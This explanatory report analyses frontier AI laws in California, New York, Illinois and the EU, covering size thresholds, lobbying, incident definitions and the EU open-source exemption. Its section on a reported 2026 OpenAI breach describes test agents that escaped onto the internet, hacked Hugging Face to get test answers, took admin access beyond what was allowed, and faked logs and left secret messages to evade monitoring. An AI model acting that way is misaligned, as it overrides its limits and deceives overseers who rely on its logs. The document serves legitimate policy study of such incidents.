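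The investors who had fought SB 1047 on behalf of startups do not appear on the September list, but they had changed tactics rather than stopped fighting. In August 2025, after Wiener had accepted the $100 million test, Andreessen Horowitz, the most prominent of these investors, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund against AI regulation. Their absence from the list therefore does not show that the exemption, which was supposed to benefit startups, won them over. According to Transformer, the industry had also shifted from complaining about harm to "Little Tech" to complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. The size test probably helped end the "Little Tech" complaint, but a bill without liability was much less frightening to startups anyway.

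The effect of the audits is harder to separate from that of the revenue threshold, because Wiener added both in July, then dropped the audits and raised the threshold in the same few weeks. Raising the threshold helped only developers with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue that had also passed 10^26 operations. No account of the bill names such a company, and there may not have been one. Dropping the audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million helped every large developer. If a large company softened its position because of the September text, these two changes are likelier reasons than the higher threshold.

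Losing the audits also weakened the law more. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that without them, the state has no systematic way to check that a company follows its own framework. It must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### How many developers are covered

Published counts differ. The Public Press named five companies that met both tests in September 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Transformer gave all but xAI as examples. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 operations. They expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

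Part of the disagreement arises because Singer and Phillips-Robins were counting models, while SB 53 covers developers from the start of training. A laboratory halfway through its first training run of threshold size already has duties, though outsiders may not know about the run. The claim that no model reaches the threshold was roughly true in mid-2024, when the Assembly committee put the largest models at about a tenth of 10^26, but it was wrong by the time Newsom signed SB 53.

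The number has probably grown since. The committee's September analysis cites a projection that some 2026 models would use about 100 times as much computing as 2023 models. If the largest models of 2023 took around 10^25 operations, the largest now should take nearly 10^27, and a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would still reach the 10^26 threshold. Five is the best-documented figure for the upper tier, but it is more likely to be too low than too high.

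The companies that SB 53 covers can't be counted exactly, because developers don't publish reliable figures for training compute and the duties in the committee's analysis don't include registering with the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed which companies should be subject to the law among the choices California had to make in implementing it.

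The compute threshold alone excludes nearly every company. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Almost all of them are banks, retailers, hospital systems and other firms that have never trained a frontier model. The revenue test matters only to the few developers that can afford to train one but do not yet have $500 million in sales.

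### Four developers

OpenAI, a large American laboratory, is in the upper tier and is subject to every duty in the law. It benefits from the exemption for models below 10^26 operations and from the narrow definition of an incident.

Suppose a well-funded startup raises $2 billion, spends $150 million of it on a training run above 10^26 operations, and has annual revenue of $40 million. SB 1047 would have covered it fully because of how much it spent on computing. Under SB 53, the tier depends on revenue, so the startup is in the lower one. It must publish the short report only when it makes the model available to someone else. If it keeps the model in-house, it need not publish anything or send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

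The test also helps fast-growing companies because it counts only the previous calendar year's revenue. If the startup earned $40 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026, it would stay in the lower tier until January 2027. AI companies have grown that fast, and a model can change a lot in a year.

*More on SB 53* presents the case for the exemption fairly, although its author dislikes the whole bill. Compliance is expensive, so applying the law to every developer might protect the incumbents from new competitors. But the essay also argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", and concludes that the exemption makes little sense if the law is meant to reduce risk.

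The objection is stronger. A company that can spend $150 million on a training run can also pay a few people to write a safety framework. Supporters of SB 53 told legislators in July that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. If so, the requirements would not have ruined a startup with a nine-figure computing budget. An exemption from audits alone would have been easier to defend, since an audit costs more and there were few auditors to hire.

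SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Releasing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the definition includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. The definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention nationality. On paper, then, a Chinese company that releases the weights of a frontier model in California has the same duties as an American one, but California might find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

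DeepSeek is the best-known developer that the compute threshold leaves out. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that its latest models would fall below the threshold, even though tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is about a twenty-eighth of the threshold. The developer of such a model would not have to produce even the short report, whatever its revenue.

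People who build on open weights are mostly outside the law too. *More on SB 53* reads it as counting only the computing operations a company performs itself, so a bank that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has no duties. A reader of the essay disputed this. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and on the reader's interpretation the bank would inherit the whole total and become a frontier developer. The essay's reading is more natural, because the definition asks how much computing power "the person has used", but the legislature could have settled the point in a sentence. It also didn't say whether the original developer has anything new to report when someone else substantially changes its model, though the trade associations had asked it to clarify this.

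Unlike New York's law, SB 53 has no exemption for universities. They hardly need one today because, as the Assembly committee noted, academic institutions lack the computing power to work at the scale of large developers. To address that shortage, the bill includes CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that depends on future funding.

The revenue test counts an organisation's revenue from every source, so it could cover a large university that crossed 10^26 operations. The University of California, which registered support for SB 53, takes in far more than $500 million a year from its hospitals, fees and grants. If it crossed the compute threshold, the definition, read literally, would make it a large frontier developer with the full set of duties, while the startup with $2 billion in the bank would not be one. A court might doubt that the legislature meant to include a public university.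 The working group had similarly warned that tests based on a developer's overall size might catch established organisations that were only exploring AI.

### New York

New York's legislators first used a spending test similar to SB 1047's. The RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 set the threshold at $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState. The Public Press compared the act with SB 53 that autumn and found the RAISE Act tougher in several ways. The RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, let state officials read parts of safety plans that companies had redacted for the public, and covered some models derived from frontier models.

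Parts of the AI industry lobbied hard against New York's RAISE Act. Singer and Phillips-Robins thought California's law might help the bill's supporters, who could argue that New York should at least match it. But opponents could also ask New York to adopt California's terms instead. Hochul's rewrite, agreed before she signed the Act in December, replaced the spending test with California's two thresholds.

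The startup from the last example spent $150 million on training and earned $40 million. The June text would have given it the full duties, but under the amended Act it is a smaller frontier developer. The amended Act also covers a few developers that the June text would have missed, because when computing is cheap enough, a training run can exceed the new threshold of 10^26 operations while costing less than the old spending floor. Overall, though, the change favours companies with a lot of investment and little revenue.

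No public record shows a company or association offering to drop its opposition in exchange for the new threshold, and the only documented return from industry is Tech:NYC's thanks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", which is evidence of pressure but not of a deal. The clearer bargain was between Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who accepted a narrower law and got her signature. Hochul also had a respectable reason for the change, because companies can comply more cheaply when two large states define the same terms in the same way.

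Accounts of New York's audit rule conflict. NYU Stern says the legislature passed an audit requirement and negotiators then quietly removed it. The California committee's July 2025 analysis also said the RAISE Act required audits, but it cited an earlier print of the bill, so it does not show what the passed version contained. The Springfield Business Journal reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify. Both 2026 accounts agree that New York has no yearly audit like the one in Illinois, but given the conflict, it is unsafe to describe the loss of audits as part of Hochul's rewrite.

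### Illinois

Illinois kept the size threshold and put audits back.

| Law | Developers with the full duties | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York, June 2025 text | At least $100 million spent on training | Accounts conflict |
| New York, as amended in March 2026 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
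| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yes, from January 2028 |

The industry split over the Illinois bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it as it went through the General Assembly, according to the Springfield Business Journal. TechNet objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

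OpenAI pressed California for a way around a lighter bill in August 2025, then backed a stricter one less than a year later. The $500 million threshold cannot explain the change, because it was the same in both bills and OpenAI was above it. There are other possible explanations. By 2026 OpenAI already had to publish a framework in California, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away. The company had also complained about having to follow different rules, so it stood to benefit from a single set of definitions across several states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and sees them as a national standard in practice.

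The delay until 2028 is the closest Illinois came to trading an exemption for political support, since it gives companies and auditors time to prepare. But nobody has publicly linked it to OpenAI's or Anthropic's support. Illinois legislators seem not to have needed to bargain over the revenue test, which they took from California and New York along with most of the rest of the text. The debate in Springfield was about what the largest developers should have to do.

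## Why did SB 53 not require OpenAI to report its 2026 security breach?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. OpenAI then made the breach public, but SB 53 did not require it to tell California.

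SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach because the breach fell outside the law's definition of a "critical safety incident." The last amendments, made about a week before the final votes, added most of the definition's limiting words. OpenAI exceeds both of the law's size thresholds, so it must report any critical safety incident within 15 days. The law does not exempt incidents that involve unreleased models. Each report must say whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the legislature clearly expected some reports about models that only the developer was using.

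### The four kinds of incident

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the final definition in its September 2025 analysis. Its July analysis contains the earlier, wider definition.

| Event | July 2025 text | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission | Always an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
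| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always an incident | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

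The breach comes closest to SB 53's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI's agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, did things that the company had not authorised. But the definition does not apply, because it requires a death or an injury and nobody has reported one.

SB 53's definition about model weights also requires that somebody be hurt, so it did not cover the breach either. The public accounts of the Hugging Face attack do not describe anyone taking the weights of an OpenAI model. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which might have put weights within reach, but access to the weights alone would not have required a report.

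The breach appears to fit two of the kinds of conduct that SB 53 says can create a catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the damage was far too small. No public estimate puts it anywhere near $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share value does not count. It would be strained to read "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as including smaller harms from a risk that could have been catastrophic, because a risk of mass death has not materialised if nobody has died. A lawyer might still argue for that reading.

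### The definition about deception

Only the last definition leaves real room for argument, because it requires neither injury nor damage. Its first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that outside investigators found agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. This condition is probably met. OpenAI could reply that the agents did this to get the answers to a test and that misleading the company was incidental, but a false log defeats monitoring whatever its purpose.

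The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers often build tests that tempt models to deceive, and without this exception they would have to report the deception those tests produced. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out, and a test of hacking skill does not obviously qualify. Mission Local describes a broader exception, summarising the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exempt the breach.

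The remaining requirement, which the legislature added in September, is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". There is a good case that it did, because hundreds of agents worked together against an outside company without OpenAI noticing, and similar behaviour directed at a hospital network or a power grid could do far more harm. But the agents were after test answers, and any link from that to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is speculative. SB 53 also gives no baseline for the increase, so OpenAI might say that it already knew its models could hack and the breach added nothing to the risk. The word "demonstrates" counts against that argument, since an event can demonstrate a risk that already existed.

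Based on the public facts, the argument for reporting is at least as strong as the argument against it. But the developer is the first to judge whether it must report, and it holds nearly all the evidence. Members of the public, including a victim such as Hugging Face, may also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review them.

### The late changes that mattered

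Under the July text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach on two grounds. The deception would have counted without proof of catastrophic risk, and the loss of control would have counted if it cost anyone money or damaged their property. If Hugging Face spent $5 million on investigating and repairing the damage, that would arguably have been enough, because the July text set no minimum. Under the final law, that expense doesn't affect whether a loss of control must be reported, and it is 0.5 per cent of the damage needed for a catastrophe.

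The July version of SB 53 would also have sent the report to the Attorney General, but the September amendments made the Office of Emergency Services the recipient instead. In 2026, the Attorney General had to investigate the breach without a report.

The legislature had a reasonable case for narrowing the July text. Because that text set no minimum for property damage, a test agent that ran up a $50 bill on a stranger's account would have caused a reportable incident. The legislature could have set a minimum of, say, $100,000, but it removed property damage from the definition altogether. As a result, a loss of control that costs another company $900 million is not reportable on that ground if nobody is hurt.

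The committee listed this narrowing among the concessions to opponents but did not say who asked for it. The San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes a records request made to find out. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no communications with Wiener's office, citing an exemption that allowed it to withhold them.

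Two smaller changes narrowed what counts as a catastrophe. The July version of the bill included a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack. The final law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes those in which a criminal closely directs the model. The July version also allowed harm to be added up across a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final law requires a single incident. That could matter for a developer whose models cause a series of smaller breaches.

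### Internal-use assessments

The July bill would have required OpenAI to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The final law instead requires it to send quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know.

One practical argument for confidentiality is that a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and TechNet objected even to confidential reporting, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state. But the July bill already let developers redact anything that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

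It is unclear whether publication would have made a difference in 2026. An honest assessment might have alerted outsiders to the weakness of OpenAI's test environment, but only if OpenAI had noticed it. The summaries might also have warned the state, since the duty to send them began six months before the breach. They are secret, so nobody outside OpenAI and the state can tell whether they mentioned the danger or whether OpenAI sent them on time.

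### Whistleblowers

An employee who saw the problem early could also have warned the state. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The July text would have protected any employee from retaliation for reporting such a concern to the Attorney General, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk.

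The final law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintained the test environment but had no such responsibility might not qualify. The law protects eligible employees when they report either a "specific and substantial" danger or a violation of SB 53 by the developer.

The San Francisco Public Press goes further and says that in most cases the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt. The committee's analysis does not support this. It describes a test of whether the employee reasonably believes there is a danger, which can be met before anyone is hurt and without the employee being proved right. But the danger must be catastrophic, and few people who noticed odd activity in May would have been confident that it was. As the trade associations pointed out, California's general whistleblower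 law covers employees who report suspected violations of law, though it might not have helped if the activity in May was alarming but legal.

The July text also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk assessors from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. The September amendments removed that protection. After the breach, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The July text would not have given them access to more evidence, but it would have left them freer to tell the state about any catastrophic risk they found.

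This is the best-documented request for a concession in SB 53. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought the concern deserved to be taken seriously because wider protection would have been more likely to be used unfairly against the companies. It is less clear what the companies gave in return. The trade associations still objected to the whistleblower section after the amendments, arguing that SB 53 should not rewrite the law for one industry.

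### The state's explanation

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local's account of the hearing includes no reasoning on the individual definitions, so it is unclear how the office dealt with the definition about deception.

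A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant companies to report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is correct, and the limit is sensible, because an office that prepares for catastrophes has little use for a report that an ordinary hacker stole an AI company's customer data. But in this case the company's own models did the hacking. A rule limited to break-ins by a developer's models would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring companies to report every data theft.

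Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company's models met the incident thresholds when SB 53 passed. If so, the legislature knew that the reporting duty would at first produce few or no reports. That is defensible for a law about future dangers, provided its definition of an incident begins to apply before the dangers are severe. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

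Newsom's office answered critics by saying that the law "was designed to be updated", but its provision for updates does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Every year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

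Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The text of the bill largely supports this claim, though Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right.

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. The breach seems to fit two of them: a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The other two are less relevant, as they concerned the escape or theft of model weights and the unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm.

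Under SB 1047, it is also doubtful whether the breach increased the risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or crime, or something comparably grave. OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers did not demonstrably make such harm more likely. It could have made a similar argument under SB 53, but SB 1047 did not require deception, so OpenAI would have had fewer ways to avoid reporting. The state would probably have received a report within 72 hours of OpenAI learning of the breach, although OpenAI could have contested its duty to report.

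Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill's audits and safety duties could have helped prevent losses of control. But the bill's requirement to assess a model's dangers before use exempted use only for training or reasonable evaluation, which might have covered OpenAI's test. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in time.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had asked for the veto, said after the breach that they did not regret it. Khanna still preferred federal regulation. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law in the two years since the veto.

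### The investigation and the lawsuit

Without a mandatory report, officials had to ask OpenAI for information. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). If the Office of Emergency Services was right about the threshold, California was no more entitled to a report on the breach than Iowa was.

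By early September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

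The California Attorney General's Office alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If the allegations are true, the narrow definition may have done the state more harm in the cases OpenAI did not publicise than in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed that attack itself, and a report under SB 53 would have been confidential. Mission Local cites a Reuters report of an earlier incident, in May, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, and SB 53 did not cover it.

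The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the unfair competition law can also cover business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own published safety framework, including the part on managing risks from internal use, whether or not an incident is reportable. The Attorney General accuses the company of ignoring its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. The penalty for a claim under SB 53 would be at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI could also defend its statements using another of the September concessions, which excuses misleading statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

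### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

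The monitoring duty would address a weakness in SB 53. The law's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor its models may have nothing to report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim.

OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and does not require that anyone was hurt. But it leaves out attacks on the developer's own systems, such as the one the Attorney General alleges, and may leave out the hijacking of a website that holds nothing confidential. A duty to monitor also does not by itself require developers to report anything to the state, so an amendment would need to connect it to the reporting duty.

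*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems. He said the new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would find monitoring harder to afford, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs. The advantage to established companies would be small if the legislature applied the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as it does with most of SB 53.

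OpenAI had good reason to look cooperative that August, because its breach had just alarmed officials in several states. That casts some doubt on its motives, but the proposal would still have made the law stricter for OpenAI.

### The bills of September 2026

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. In September, Newsom signed two bills on independent verification of AI, AB 1405 and SB 813. Both were introduced in early 2025, so the breach cannot have prompted them, though it may have helped them pass. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a state enrolment system for AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify that AI developers met safety standards.

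Verification is closer to the audits that Wiener dropped from SB 53 than to the incident definition. A good verifier might find that a company's monitoring is too weak to detect a breakout. But a system for approving verifiers does not by itself require any developer to hire one, and it does not change which events developers must report.

The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 itself. Wiener told reporters in November 2025 that he had no plans to update it. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure.

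## What did the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act buy, and which models receive it?

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from three duties, unless the model is capable enough to be classified as posing "systemic risk". California's SB 53, by contrast, imposes the same duties on developers whether or not they publish a model's weights.

To count as open-source under the Act, a model needs a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and its developer must publish basic information about it. Releasing the weights is not enough, because the licence of an open-weight model may forbid some uses or require payment for them.

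Negotiators agreed the exemption in December 2023, in the middle of an argument about whether the Act should regulate AI models at all.

### Parliament and the governments

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council of member governments settled its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council's text covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to decide later which high-risk rules should apply to it.

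In June 2023 Parliament went much further, proposing binding duties for developers of "foundation models", its name for large general-purpose models. These included a duty to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Parliament also proposed an exemption for free and open-source AI components, but excluded foundation models from it. The exemption open models now have was therefore not in Parliament's mandate, and emerged during negotiations with the governments.

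### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, fought Parliament's plan. Both wanted the Act to regulate the applications people build with AI but not the underlying models.

The fullest account of Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Mistral, which had 22 employees, was founded in April 2023, and just over two months later its representatives met Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior official for digital policy. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022 and while in that job had said "we need more regulation". Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf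 Scholz. In its lobbying papers, the company argued against any regulation of models, and the German government took up that argument.

In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies at a summit. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". In November the three governments circulated a joint paper in which they rejected binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Developers would publish "model cards", short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails.

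The other negotiators had to take this seriously because France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the law in the Council. Four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these three represent about 47 per cent.

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the start-ups "tipped the scales". It documents their access very well, but their influence is harder to prove. The best evidence is a remark by Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up, Dust, who wrote after a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state announce it the next. But an internal German memo from April 2023, before most of Aleph Alpha's meetings, had already recommended that the economy ministry make itself visible on AI. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also lobbying against Parliament's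 plan. The start-ups probably strengthened a position that Paris and Berlin found attractive anyway, because it promised them European competitors to the American companies.

### The December compromise

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a report by the news site Euractiv on its terms for general-purpose models. All developers of these models would have some transparency duties, and developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations would automatically have heavier ones. Only a few listed duties in the Act would apply to open-source models.

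Mistral and Aleph Alpha had wanted no rules for models, but the Act has binding duties for them, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Parliament's broad duty to assess risks, however, now applied only to models above the threshold. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was then the only system that met it, so no European company had the heavier duties.

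Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both asked for lighter rules, and they accepted the final Act after getting some of what they asked for. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable", although he still objected to disclosing business secrets. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called it "fine" and credited late improvements.

It is much less clear who asked for the open-source exemption. Open Future, a European think tank that works on open licensing, had written a joint policy paper with open-source AI developers that summer. The paper proposed basic duties for every model and further duties for advanced ones, and the negotiators agreed to roughly that. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), its co-founder Paul Keller complained that the negotiators had then added an exemption for open models. He wanted them to keep the exemption for open-source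 systems and remove the one for models. So some of the best-organised advocates of open AI thought the exemption for models was a mistake.

Mistral was an obvious beneficiary because it had released its first model under a fully open licence in September 2023, and supporting a French open-source company suited the French government. But no published account shows Mistral or France demanding this clause, so the view that it was one of the concessions that won French support is an inference from who gained.

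The ambassadors of the 27 member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Germany had announced its support a few days earlier, and France withheld its support until almost the last moment. Parliament approved the text on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council formally adopted the Act in May.

The package as a whole very likely won over the three governments, which could have blocked the law with one ally, but the open-source exemption was a small part of it. The 10^25 threshold spared Mistral from having to test its models and manage their risks, while the exemption spared it some paperwork. France would probably still have voted yes if the negotiators had kept the threshold and dropped the exemption.

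### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Mistral released a new flagship model, Mistral Large, the same day without publishing its weights.

The news embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American technology. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who asked whether the companies were already planning the deal during the negotiations. He reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed large American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership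 under competition law.

None of this proves that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral was a young company with high computing bills, so it had its own reasons to oppose the rules and to want Microsoft's money. The deal did weaken the political argument for leniency, since the start-up that was supposed to make Europe independent now relied partly on an American cloud, but the governments had already approved the text.

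### What the exemption covers

The Act has separate open-source exemptions for models and systems. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT, the product built around it, is a system.

Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans, or are subject to its transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and image generators. An open-source program that ranks job applicants is still covered because it is high-risk, and an open-source chatbot must still tell people that they are talking to a machine. The exemption therefore does very little, since it applies mostly to low-risk systems, which would have had hardly any duties under the Act anyway.

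The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which duties the exemption for models removes under Articles 53(2) and 54(6).

| Duty of the model's developer | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
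| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Not required | Applies |

The December draft said that the Act "shall not apply" to open models, with listed exceptions. The final text instead lists the duties that open developers may skip, so any duty the drafters did not think to list still applies to those developers.

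The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and the economy, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. The second reason also explains why developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Publishing a model's weights doesn't tell a novelist or a newspaper whether the developer used their work.

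### Why the most capable models lose it

The same reasoning does not extend to systemic risk. Weights are billions of numbers, and publishing them does not show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, so somebody has to test it. The Act's preamble adds that safety measures are harder to apply once a developer has released a model openly.

A developer must estimate its training computation before the main training run and tell the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed 10^25 operations. The estimate must include later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate any private synthetic data for training, even data the developer discards. An error of up to 30 per cent is allowed.

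A model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Act applies the systemic-risk label to models whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this standard will rise as the best models improve. The developer of an open model well behind the leaders could submit benchmark scores and argue that the label no longer applies. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the guidelines treat those as a way of managing the risk rather than as proof that none exists. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable or influential enough, even if its licence is open.

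### Licences and payment

The Act does not define a "free and open-source licence" in detail, so a great deal depended on the guidelines, which the Commission published in July 2025. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A licence fails if it:

- allows only research or other non-commercial use
- forbids people to pass the model on
- requires an extra licence from products with more than a certain number of users
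- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence can require users to credit the developer or to share altered versions on the same terms. It can also restrict uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

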